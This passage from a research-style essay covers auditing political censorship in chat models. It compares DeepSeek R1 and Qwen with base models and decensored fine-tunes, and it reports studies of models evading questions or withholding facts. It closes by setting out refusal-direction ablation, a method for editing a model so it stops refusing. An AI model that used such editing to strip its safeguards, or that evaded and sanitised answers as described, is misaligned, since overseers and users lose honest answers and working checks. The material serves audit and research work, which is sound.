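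ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data could explain these refusals in Qwen and Gemma, but not in LLaMA 1, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, often in short, blunt sentences, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. A comment under the post reports the same test on Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests in a plain "User" and "Assistant" format, and all of them when the prompt first described the assistant as helpful and polite. Readers of the post suggested that a base model predicts what an assistant would do, and that assistants in ordinary writing turn down criminal requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found related evidence inside two larger models, where the assistant character of the chat versions seems to derive mainly from helpful human roles already present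 in the base models.

Later studies found that newer base models also refuse harmful requests, but at very different rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, while Meta's chat version refused 98%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates on 200 harmful requests of 97.5% for the Qwen base checkpoint, 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral.

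Du and colleagues also tested a Llama model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning on Tulu 3, a public set of instructions, and it refused 99%. Text from the same set made up only 1.1% of Olmo 3's mid-training data, so it may have affected the Olmo base much less.

Some developers now deliberately train refusal into the base model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds generated dialogues in which a model declines harmful requests and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses pretraining to teach models to reflect on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against its ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two base models with this training.

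These figures all concern harmful requests. Political evasion could enter a base model in the same way, but there is less evidence of this. A comment on Kissane and colleagues' post quotes Alibaba's Qwen2 report, which states that Qwen models helped write the pretraining text. If those models were already censored, the new base would score lower on the suspect topic, and the raw gap would understate the loss. Post-training seems to have added at least part of the political evasion in Qwen2.5. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base to match the chat version's internal activity on harmless text, and the two still diverged sharply on China-sensitive prompts. The paper notes that such a comparison cannot show whether the difference was deliberate.

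An auditor should check whether the developer's technical report describes mid-training and, if possible, also test a checkpoint from before that stage. That checkpoint will be generally weaker and may lack facts learned in mid-training, so it works best as a second reference alongside the final base model.

### Getting answers from a base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model given a bare question may just repeat it or supply background instead of answering. An auditor who marks all these outputs as wrong will underestimate what the model knows.

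The usual remedy is to put a few example questions with good answers before the real question. The most likely continuation is then another answer in the same style. Lin and colleagues compared several prompts on 800 ordinary requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The scores below are for factuality.

| Model and prompt | Factuality | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b base, template without examples | 3.14 | 162 |
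| Llama-2-7b base, plain examples | 3.56 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7b base, examples chosen for each question | 4.00 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7b base, URIAL | 4.16 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7b chat model | 4.26 | 247 |

URIAL, a prompt by Lin and colleagues, describes a helpful assistant and then gives three carefully written examples. The base model trails the chat model by 1.12 points without examples and by 0.10 with URIAL. The base's weights are the same in both cases, so most of the first gap came from the prompt. With URIAL, the Mistral-7b base scored higher than its chat version, 4.50 to 4.29.

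URIAL would be a poor choice for auditing censorship, though. It describes the assistant as able to refuse controversial topics, and one of its examples is a cautious reply to a question about torturing a friend. When Lin and colleagues added five more examples, one of them on safety, the Llama base's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 and its factuality score fell to 4.09. An auditor should write examples that contain no refusals or disclaimers and cover subjects unrelated to the test, because an example about one suppressed protest would hint at the answer to a question about another.

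Giving worked examples only to the base model favours it, because the examples also show the desired length and style. The fairest design uses the same wording for both models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave the base model plain text and gave the chat model the same wording inside the chat template, the fixed markup around a user's message. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) matched its prompts less carefully. The Qwen3-1.7B base model produced gibberish in chat format, so it received plain prompts while the chat version received chat-formatted ones. According to the paper, its result therefore mixes the effects of training and format, and worked examples in a matched format would have been cleaner.

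Base models are also more sensitive to small details of the prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), almost all chat models were less sensitive to the prompt than their bases, and for most models the first worked example reduced the sensitivity more than any later one. But even with examples in the prompt, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between them could shift accuracy by 30 points. An auditor should write several versions of the prompt in advance and report the results of all of them, because picking the best one afterwards favours whichever model was tried with more prompts.

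Another technique is to write the opening of a document, such as an encyclopedia entry, whose natural continuation contains the fact. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used this kind of prompt to make base models imitate people. The prompt was a Reddit thread or a transcript that contained no instructions and ended at the next speaker's name.

Document openings suit a base model well because pretraining taught it to continue documents. But the continuation reflects what the model expects in that kind of document. An opening in the style of a Chinese state newspaper may elicit the official account even from a base model that could give another one. The chat model should receive the same opening; otherwise, the base model has an easier test.

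Auditors can also avoid free text by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Du and colleagues showed the models two true and two false statements with their labels, then a new statement, and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as the next word. This works even on a chat model that would refuse an open question. But it tests recognition, which is easier than recall, and random guessing is right half the time. If the fixed answers are whole sentences, they should be similar in length, because longer sentences usually have lower total probabilities.

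Only the ranking of the answers is safe to compare between a base and a chat model. Suppose the base model gives a true statement a 60% probability of being TRUE and the chat model gives it 95%. Both are right, and the chat model's higher probability may reflect overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, so answers they give a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Post-training makes calibration worse even when it improves accuracy. *BaseCal* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence after post-training, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found it regardless of the chat template.

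The cause inside the models is unclear. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which affect how confident a model is, but these were too similar in the base and chat models to explain the difference. A base model's better calibration also doesn't make its confidence scores reliable for a chat model's answers. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the base model's scores did worse than self-consistency, the agreement among repeated answers, for all five Qwen3 models.

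Repeated sampling works with any format that produces free text, and the average over attempts shows how often the model is right. Counting a question as answered if any attempt succeeds would be misleading, because a model that is right 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of passing in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). This rule also favours the model with more varied answers, which is probably the base, since post-training tends to make models more confident.

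### One question in three formats

Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, opposed using force against the Tiananmen Square protesters in 1989. He lost his post and lived under house arrest until he died in 2005. An auditor could test in three ways whether the models have learned these facts.

| Format | Text for both models | What a correct result means |
|---|---|---|
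| Worked examples | Three solved questions on other subjects, then "Question: What happened to Zhao Ziyang after June 1989? Answer:" | The model gives the fact when asked |
| Document opening | "Zhao Ziyang (1919–2005) was a Chinese politician. After losing his post in 1989, he spent the rest of his life" | The model gives the fact when the text leads up to it |
| Fixed answers | Labelled true and false statements, then "Zhao Ziyang spent his last years under house arrest. This statement is:" | The model recognises the fact, or guesses correctly |

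If the base model completes the document correctly but fails the question, it learned the fact but the worked examples didn't elicit it. A comparison based only on questions would understate the chat model's loss. If the base model succeeds only with the fixed answers, the auditor needs many more fixed-answer questions, including false statements about Zhao, to distinguish weak knowledge from guessing. If the base model fails in all three formats, it may never have learned the fact, and a wrong answer from the chat model is not evidence of degradation.

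Comparing how the chat model completes the document with how it answers the question can be even more informative. If it completes the document with "under house arrest" but answers the question with a stock phrase, the model still encodes the fact and leaves it out of the answer. The auditor then depends much less on the base model.

### Post-training's effect on stored knowledge

Chat models can also lose facts that nobody trained them to hide. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the Mistral-7b base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its name to Meta, while the chat version answered that it had not. An auditor needs to know how common ordinary forgetting is before treating a loss as suspicious.

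Lin and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7b token by token. In the chat model's answers, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's top prediction, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However" and "sorry". This suggests that the chat model gets most of its knowledge from the base model. But the base model predicted each token after being given the chat model's preceding text, and base models often continue a false answer once it has begun. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the two models would have produced the same answer independently.

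Du and colleagues looked for where models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one part of its internal activity with the activity from a true statement about Paris. If the output moved towards TRUE, that part helped to store the fact. On seven sets of statements, the resulting maps of where facts are stored in the Llama-3.1-8B base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activity copied from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but activity copied from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations and added new ones.

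They also found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. On the chat model, a detector trained on the base model performed within 4 percentage points of one trained on the chat model itself on all six datasets. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports similar continuity in the same Llama pair. Nine of the ten later components most involved in sycophantic agreement were the same in the base and chat models, and their average effects were almost identical.

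This suggests that post-training is more likely to hide a fact than to erase it. But Du and colleagues used simple statements about topics such as cities, numbers and translations, and mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The same may not hold for contested political history.

Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting question by question, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others in an average. Suppose a base model scores 60% on a test with four options per question and the chat model scores 70%. Answers might have changed from right to wrong on 12% of the questions and from wrong to right on 22%. Some of these changes are luck. With three wrong options for every right one, the formula estimates the base model's lucky guesses as a third of its 40% errors, or 13.3% of all questions. Multiplying this by the chat model's 30% error rate gives 4%. Subtracting that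 from the 12% leaves 8% of the questions counted as forgotten.

This correction is probably too small, because the questions the base guessed on are also harder than average for the chat model. If the chat model had kept everything the base knew, it would still guess on 40% of the questions. The base would get a quarter of these right by luck, and the chat model would miss three quarters of the ones the base got right, or 7.5% of the whole test. Running the base twice and counting the changes would show directly how many to expect from chance.

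Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of models and training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate after instruction tuning, or after reasoning training that started from a base model, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. Mathematics improved, and reasoning training also brought large gains in logic. Political history is closer to culture than to mathematics, so an audit that used mathematics as its control topic could find a large adjusted gap even if there were no censorship.

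Some of the measured forgetting was also a failure to follow the answer format. One group of code models gave a number where the test required the letter of an option. A mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. An auditor should therefore read the chat model's wrong answers to questions the base model got right before counting those questions as losses.

### Signs of a bad comparison

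A base model that trails the chat model far behind on the control topics is a weak reference. Suppose the chat model scores 52% on the suspect topic and 74% on the control, while the base scores 40% and 30%. The adjusted gap is −12 − (−44) = 32 points, but this is correct only if the base has the same 44-point handicap on both topics. If its handicap on the suspect topic is only 30 points, the true loss is 18 points. Better prompts may reduce the handicap. If they don't, a reference that behaves like a chat model will be more reliable.

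Results that depend on the prompt format are another warning sign. The raw gap will often change between worked examples and document openings, because the base model performs better with one format. The adjusted gap should change much less, because both topics use the same format. If the adjusted gap switches between a loss and a gain, the comparison doesn't support a conclusion about the topic.

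The auditor should also check whether the base model produces chat-style refusals. Phrases such as "I don't know how to" are common in ordinary writing, but "As an AI" suggests that the pretraining text included a chat model's output. If phrases of the second kind appear mainly on the suspect topic, the base has probably absorbed some of the behaviour under investigation, and the comparison will understate the degradation. Prompting the base with the opening of a document that doesn't involve an assistant may still elicit the answers. If it doesn't, the auditor needs an earlier checkpoint or a different reference.

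Chat markup in the base model's output can distort the scores too. In a trial for *Olmo 3*, mid-training on conversations with special chat markers made the base model produce the markers in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it scored 46.02. The markers had mainly kept the grading program from finding the answers, so a score near zero is a reason to inspect the raw output first.

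## Using an uncensored fine-tune as the reference: R1-1776

Using an uncensored fine-tune as the reference avoids most of the difficulty of getting answers from a base model. The fine-tune takes the same prompts as the chat model, in the same chat format, and gives the same kind of reply. The drawback is that its developers trained it on the subject under investigation.

### What the added examples teach

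Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of an example answer more probable. Suppose an example answer about Tiananmen Square gives a date and a death toll and criticises the government. The company that wrote it may have wanted only to stop the model from refusing, but training on it also teaches the model the date, the death toll and the criticism.

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Lin therefore recommends checking for lost abilities and shifted values after fine-tuning.

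A fairly small amount of text can shift a model's slant. Fortune (2026) reports that after researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, it gave answers friendlier to Beijing nearly 80% of the time. Examples critical of Beijing could presumably push a model in the other direction.

Fine-tuning can also make the model's answers less accurate. The model may learn any mistake in an example answer, and because many facts share the same weights, an example about one dissident may alter what the model writes about another. If every example gives a full and confident answer, the model also learns to answer any question on the subject that way, even when it has little information to draw on. It may then invent a plausible career for an activist whom its pretraining texts barely mentioned.

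These changes mostly affect the suspect topic because the examples are about that topic. The reference distortion therefore doesn't cancel in the adjusted gap. If the control score is unchanged and a fine-tune gains 12 points from facts in its examples but loses 5 through invented details, the adjusted gap is 7 points too large. If it gains 5 and loses 12, the gap is 7 points too small.

### How Perplexity made R1-1776

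Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor, and Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier to find user questions on these topics. As Neowin reports in *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company kept only questions that users had allowed it to train on, and removed those containing personal information. About 40,000 prompts remained.

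Perplexity then needed an answer to each prompt, and it called finding accurate, well-reasoned ones one of its biggest challenges. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the answers as factual, with written reasoning in R1's usual manner. Perplexity did not disclose where it got the answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

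An auditor needs to know this because another language model may have written the answers, and R1-1776 could then have learned that model's mistakes and omissions. If the auditor used the same model to grade responses or write the answer key, R1-1776 would get credit for agreeing with the model it learned from.

eWeek describes one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1-1776 gave a detailed analysis, which included the risk that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. The second answer is much more useful to a reader. It doesn't show how much of the analysis R1 could already have produced, because Perplexity's examples may have covered similar questions.

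Perplexity tested R1-1776 on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. According to its model card, *R1 1776*, human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that R1 censored about 85% of the prompts, the older DeepSeek-V3 about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%, o3-mini about 1%, and GPT-4o and R1-1776 none.

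These results are good evidence that R1-1776 answers the questions Perplexity had in mind. But Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test prompts, and does not say on the card whether the test covered topics outside the 300. The graders also looked for evasion and sanitised replies, so a fluent answer with a wrong date could pass.

### Why unchanged maths scores are weak evidence

Perplexity also compared R1-1776 with R1 on four public benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), DROP (reading comprehension), and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On the first three, the scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME, R1-1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem contest. Perplexity concluded that the fine-tuning had not affected the model's core reasoning.

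A model can keep its mathematical ability while changing completely on one political subject. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions and up to 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. They then asked it 200 new questions about Taiwan.

With ten added examples, the model censored 82% of the questions, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Its scores on two benchmarks gave almost no sign of this change. It scored 84.6% on MATH-500 without the Taiwan examples and 81.2% with all 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 41.9% to 43.4%.

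As the number of Taiwan examples grew, the model also gave more stock answers to questions on other sensitive Chinese topics and more often answered ordinary science questions without writing out any reasoning. Perplexity used over a thousand times as many examples, so its training could also have affected subjects beyond the 300 topics.

Some of Perplexity's own claim is also in doubt. Microsoft later trained a decensored version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1, and published a comparison of the three models in Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. Some of its results were:

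| Benchmark | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| MMLU, humanities | 79.4% | 78.4% | 80.1% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 89.7% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

Compared with R1, R1-1776 lost 8.4 points on the Chinese mathematics problems and almost nothing on the English ones. Microsoft calls this a "significant regression". The Chinese test has 250 problems, so the loss is 21 problems, or about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. But the full comparison covers 21 benchmarks, and chance alone would produce at least one difference this large about a fifth of the time. R1-1776 also scored 2 to 6 points below R1 on all five coding tests. Microsoft was promoting a rival model, so another group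 should repeat these tests.

If the Chinese result is real, it would distort an audit conducted in Chinese with mathematics as the control topic. The auditor would find a raw gap of −8.4 points on mathematics, and subtracting it would add 8.4 points to the adjusted gap, even if R1-1776 were a perfect reference on the suspect topic.

### The R1dacted comparison of R1 and R1-1776

Naseh and colleagues wanted to isolate what they call local censorship, which affects one model's answers but not most other models'. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many were requests for something harmful, so a model could have refused them for reasons that weren't political.

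They therefore made their own set. They took 96 categories from material collected by China Digital Times, an independent media organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They used GPT-4o to generate 1,164 questions and took many more candidates from Twitter and Reddit. The researchers removed any prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe. They gave the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 English prompts that it censored.

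R1 gave a stock answer to 97.3% of these prompts and openly refused to answer the other 2.7%. In both cases, it skipped its usual written reasoning. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and predicted reunification under the Communist Party. R1-1776 did not censor its answers to any of the 10,030 prompts.

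The researchers then compared the content of the answers. They drew 600 prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. For each prompt, they collected one answer from R1-1776 and one from the original R1, which they had prompted to reason first. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, chose the more factually accurate answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 also judged which answer was closer to one by o3-mini-high.

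| Comparison | Original R1 preferred | R1-1776 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, judged by o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Factual accuracy, judged by GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| Closeness to o3-mini-high, judged by GPT-4.1 | 69.83% | 30.17% |

One question was about Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. R1-1776 described him as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and mentioned that he helped found the China Democracy Party and signed Charter 08.

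The mistakes would fit a typical biography of a famous Chinese dissident, as one would expect if the model had learned to answer confidently on this subject. One example can't establish that this training caused them, because language models also invent biographies without it. But if the answer key lists Qin's party and his signature and not his whereabouts in 1989, a grader can't use it to score the claim that he led students that year. An auditor should have the grader count claims that aren't in the key and check a sample of them against documents.

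### How far to trust the graders' preferences

With 600 pairs, the standard error of each percentage is about 2 points, so probably none of the three results is due to chance. The main uncertainty is how to interpret the percentages.

A preference between two answers doesn't show how accurate either one is. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims, and R1 gets 19 right while R1-1776 gets 18 right. A perfect grader would prefer R1 every time, even though the models are 95% and 90% accurate. The graders would also have had to choose one answer when both were equally good or equally bad. The 62.5% therefore cannot be used as a score in the formula for the adjusted gap.

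The graders also relied on their training rather than an answer key drawn from documents. Many of the questions concern obscure people and events that o3 and GPT-4.1 may have little information about, so they may reward an answer for being cautious or well organised. Both graders come from the same company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated graders. An auditor who repeated the test should show each pair in both orders, in case a grader tends to favour the first answer.

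The comparison with o3-mini-high is the hardest to interpret. Naseh and colleagues treated this model as relatively unbiased on Chinese subjects, but another model's answers could resemble its answers in length, tone or caution as well as accuracy. If o3-mini-high gave a guarded summary of a dispute and R1-1776 gave a blunt and correct one, R1-1776 would do worse in the comparison. The researchers also used o3-mini-high to select the prompts, dropping those it flagged.

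A control topic would help here too. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, R1 stood out on Chinese subjects but not on 100 questions about sensitive American politics. The same check could show whether R1-1776 differs from o3-mini-high only on China or on politics in general. If it differs only on China, Perplexity's fine-tuning examples are the likely cause.

Even so, the factual comparison is a reason for caution about R1-1776. It differs from R1 only in Perplexity's additional training, and both graders preferred R1's answers. If this reflects a real loss of accuracy, R1-1776's answers understate what R1 has learned, and an audit that uses R1-1776 as the reference may miss part of the degradation.

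### Selecting prompts by the suspect model's behaviour

Naseh and colleagues also gave their 10,030 prompts to several other models. DeepSeek-V3, the general chat model built from the same base as R1, gave stock answers to 12.92% of them and refused 0.48%. DeepSeek's six distilled models censored at most 0.30%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 prompts.

The prompts are in the set because R1 censored them, so R1's rate is 100% by construction. V3's much lower rate on them therefore doesn't show that V3 is nearly free of censorship or could serve as a reference for R1. Casademunt and colleagues introduced the same bias when they chose the questions that Qwen3-32B had answered worst. Suppose two models each censor half of 1,000 prompts, and their choices are unrelated. If an auditor keeps only the 500 prompts that the first model censored, the first model's rate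 is 100% and the second's is about 50%. If the auditor selects by the second model's answers instead, the rates are reversed.

Luck adds to the effect here too, because a question that R1 censors only seven times in ten can enter the set and then count as fully censored. A second run of R1 on the same prompts would probably produce a rate somewhat below 100%, which would be the proper comparison for V3.

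China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, analysed a third test, in which the non-profit SpeechMap.ai put 50 China-sensitive questions to several Chinese models, including V3 and R1. An AI grader sorted the replies into complete answers, evasions and refusals. In Chinese, V3 answered 52% of the questions completely and R1 answered 30%. The table below counts both evasions and refusals as censored.

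| Prompts | R1 censored | V3 censored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1dacted*, selected by R1's behaviour | 100% | 13.4% | 86.6 points |
| Perplexity, frequently censored topics | about 85% | about 73% | about 12 points |
| SpeechMap.ai, 50 questions in Chinese | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

Besides selection, the tests differed in language and in how they defined censorship. *R1dacted* used English prompts, while Perplexity used several languages. But the first measured difference in censorship is so much larger than the others that using it to estimate what DeepSeek added when it trained R1 would be unwise.

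The low figures for the distilled models are just as uncertain. *R1dacted* reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama version censored 0.15% of the paper's prompts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that the same model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and other sensitive topics. In that study, the model wrote six requests about each topic, and the researchers counted a topic as refused if at least half of the requests failed. The choice of prompts and the counting rule can therefore strongly affect the result.

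The same problem affects comparisons between languages. GPT-4o translated the *R1dacted* prompts into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, and R1 censored 99.57%, 81.34% and 61.16% of them, respectively. The differences among these three rates are informative, but the 100% rate for English is not, because the researchers selected the prompts based on R1's English answers.

More seriously for R1-1776, the set leaves out prompts that R1 answered. China Media Project found in its own tests that the original R1 often used subtler methods, such as withholding facts or avoiding sensitive terms. A prompt that led to such an answer would not have met the *R1dacted* definition of censorship, so it could not have entered the set. R1-1776's perfect record on the 10,030 prompts therefore can't show whether it fills in the facts that R1 leaves out of otherwise normal answers, and an auditor needs a reference mainly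 to find those omissions.

Naseh and colleagues also made a question set better suited to an audit. They had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions for each of the 96 categories and counted all 2,880, whether or not R1 censored them. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, but only 76.67% of those about the Dalai Lama and 66.67% of those about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of 1958. Running R1-1776 and V3 on the same questions would give a fairer comparison and include some answers in which R1 engaged with the subject.

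### Results in Chinese and the compressed copy

The first outside tests of R1-1776 found that it had changed much less in Chinese than in English. China Media Project (2025) tried Perplexity's free version in March. In English, the model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than R1, but its Chinese answers were largely unaltered and still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times". BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes a test in which the developer xlr8harder put 50 requests to several models. R1-1776 refused many of those written in Chinese. Rockwell, a scholar whom TechCrunch interviewed, pointed out that machine-translated requests may miss the less direct ways in which native speakers criticise their government.

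Microsoft got a very different result with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on subjects that R1 tended to block. R1-1776 answered 99.1% of them, so it failed on about 30. Microsoft's table doesn't break the results down by language, but if each language had 300 prompts and all 30 failures were in Chinese, R1-1776 would still have answered 90% of the Chinese prompts.

Part of the conflict may come from what counts as an answer. Microsoft also rated how well each reply addressed the question on a scale from 0 to 4, and R1-1776 scored only 2.76. A model that responds to a question about Taiwan with an official slogan has still replied, and Microsoft's grading rules determine whether that reply counted as uncensored.

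The testers may also have used different copies of the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* found that Perplexity's API censored much more than the released weights did. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running weights rounded to 8 bits, while the company had evaluated the 16-bit version. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, after both early tests. But the rounding can't fully explain China Media Project's finding, because the 8-bit model in *Discovering Forbidden Topics* was also heavily censored in English.

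Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's API. R1-1776 censored none of their 10,030 prompts, so they probably queried it after the fix. If they queried it before then, rounding errors could have contributed to its weaker performance on facts.

Rounding the weights can bring back behaviour that fine-tuning on 40,000 examples had removed, possibly because fine-tuning changed each weight only slightly and rounding erased many of the changes. If so, R1-1776 still contains much of R1's censorship in a suppressed form. An auditor can watch for its return by counting replies with no written reasoning and reading them. In a sample of 300 replies from the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1, 96% of refusals had no written reasoning. But only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals, and the rest included short harmless answers and long statements of the official position, so the count alone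 does not measure censorship.

Perplexity trained R1-1776 from the January 2025 version of R1. DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, in May. R1-0528 fully answered only one of SpeechMap.ai's 50 questions in Chinese, although it was slightly more open than the original R1 in English. Comparing R1-0528 with R1-1776 would mix the effects of Perplexity's training with those of everything DeepSeek changed in the update.

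### MAI-DS-R1 and compressed variants as second references

A second uncensored fine-tune of the same model helps to distinguish a real loss from an effect of one company's training examples. For R1, the obvious candidate is MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft released in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where users had reported bias, and 110,000 examples from the public Tulu 3 collection that teach a model to decline harmful or impossible requests.

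R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets, so MAI-DS-R1 is less likely to have learned facts from an outside source, which is the main worry about R1-1776. But R1 may have repeated its own omissions and false statements in the examples, and the training would then have reinforced them.

MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of Microsoft's blocked prompts, and R1-1776 answered 99.1%. The ratings of how well the replies addressed the question were much further apart, at 1.68 for R1, 2.76 for R1-1776 and 3.62 for MAI-DS-R1. R1's raw gap is therefore 1.08 points against R1-1776 and 1.94 points, or 80% larger, against MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft designed the scale, chose the prompts and trained MAI-DS-R1, and the scale measures relevance, not truth. Still, the choice of reference can greatly change the estimate of how good R1's answers could have been, even when it barely changes the estimate of how often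 R1 censors.

MAI-DS-R1 has distortions of its own. It scored 10 points above R1 on LiveCodeBench, so it would be a doubtful reference for an audit of code. Its safety training also made it more cautious. On 320 harmful requests from a public test, R1 gave harmful answers to 44.1%, R1-1776 to 48.1% and MAI-DS-R1 to 20.9%. If an audit includes borderline requests, such as how to organise an illegal protest, MAI-DS-R1 may refuse some that an undegraded R1 would answer.

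The two references are most useful when an auditor compares them question by question. If R1-1776 gives a fact that R1 and MAI-DS-R1 both leave out, R1-1776 may have learned it from Perplexity's examples. If MAI-DS-R1 also gives the fact, it is more likely that the fact was already in R1, because Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on answers that R1 generated. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that a claim is true, since both started from R1's weights and may have kept the same false statements.

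Compressed "uncensored" versions of R1 are less suitable. JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*, a blog post, mentions DeepSeek R1 Slim, which the company Multiverse Computing compressed by 55% and decensored with what it calls quantum-inspired methods. Compression can remove knowledge, and rare facts about Chinese politics may be among the first lost. A low score from such a model might therefore reflect missing facts, remaining censorship or both. To distinguish these causes, an auditor would need a copy of R1 compressed in the same way but not decensored.

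Practical limits may still push auditors towards compressed copies. Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, a page of model data, lists no public API for R1-1776. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on that marketplace has served Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025. An auditor who wants to use either model has to run the weights, and 671 billion parameters at 16 bits take up more than 1.3 terabytes of memory. R1-1776's model card links to a dozen compressed versions by other developers, any of which could have regained some of R1's censorship. Before using one, the auditor should give a sample of the suspect questions to both the compressed and the 16-bit weights. The hardware for the 16-bit weights would only need to be rented for a short time.

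## Using a model with its refusals ablated as the reference

An ablated model is a chat model edited so that it stops refusing. Unlike R1-1776, it has learned no new answers. If it repeatedly gives a specific fact that the chat model refused to give, the fact was almost certainly already in the chat model's weights. If it doesn't give the fact, that is much weaker evidence that the chat model lacked it, because ablation targets only refusals and can damage other abilities.

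### The refusal direction and its removal

For each token of a prompt, a model keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers read and add to. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the list has 2,560 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. Some directions in that space correspond to features of the text or of the coming reply.

To find the direction for refusal, a researcher records the activations on a set of prompts that the model refuses and a set that it answers. If μ is the mean activation on the refused prompts and ν the mean on the answered ones, the refusal direction is

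r = μ − ν

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length 1. The component of an activation x along this direction is the number r̂ᵀx, which tends to be higher for prompts that the model refuses. Ablation subtracts this component:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

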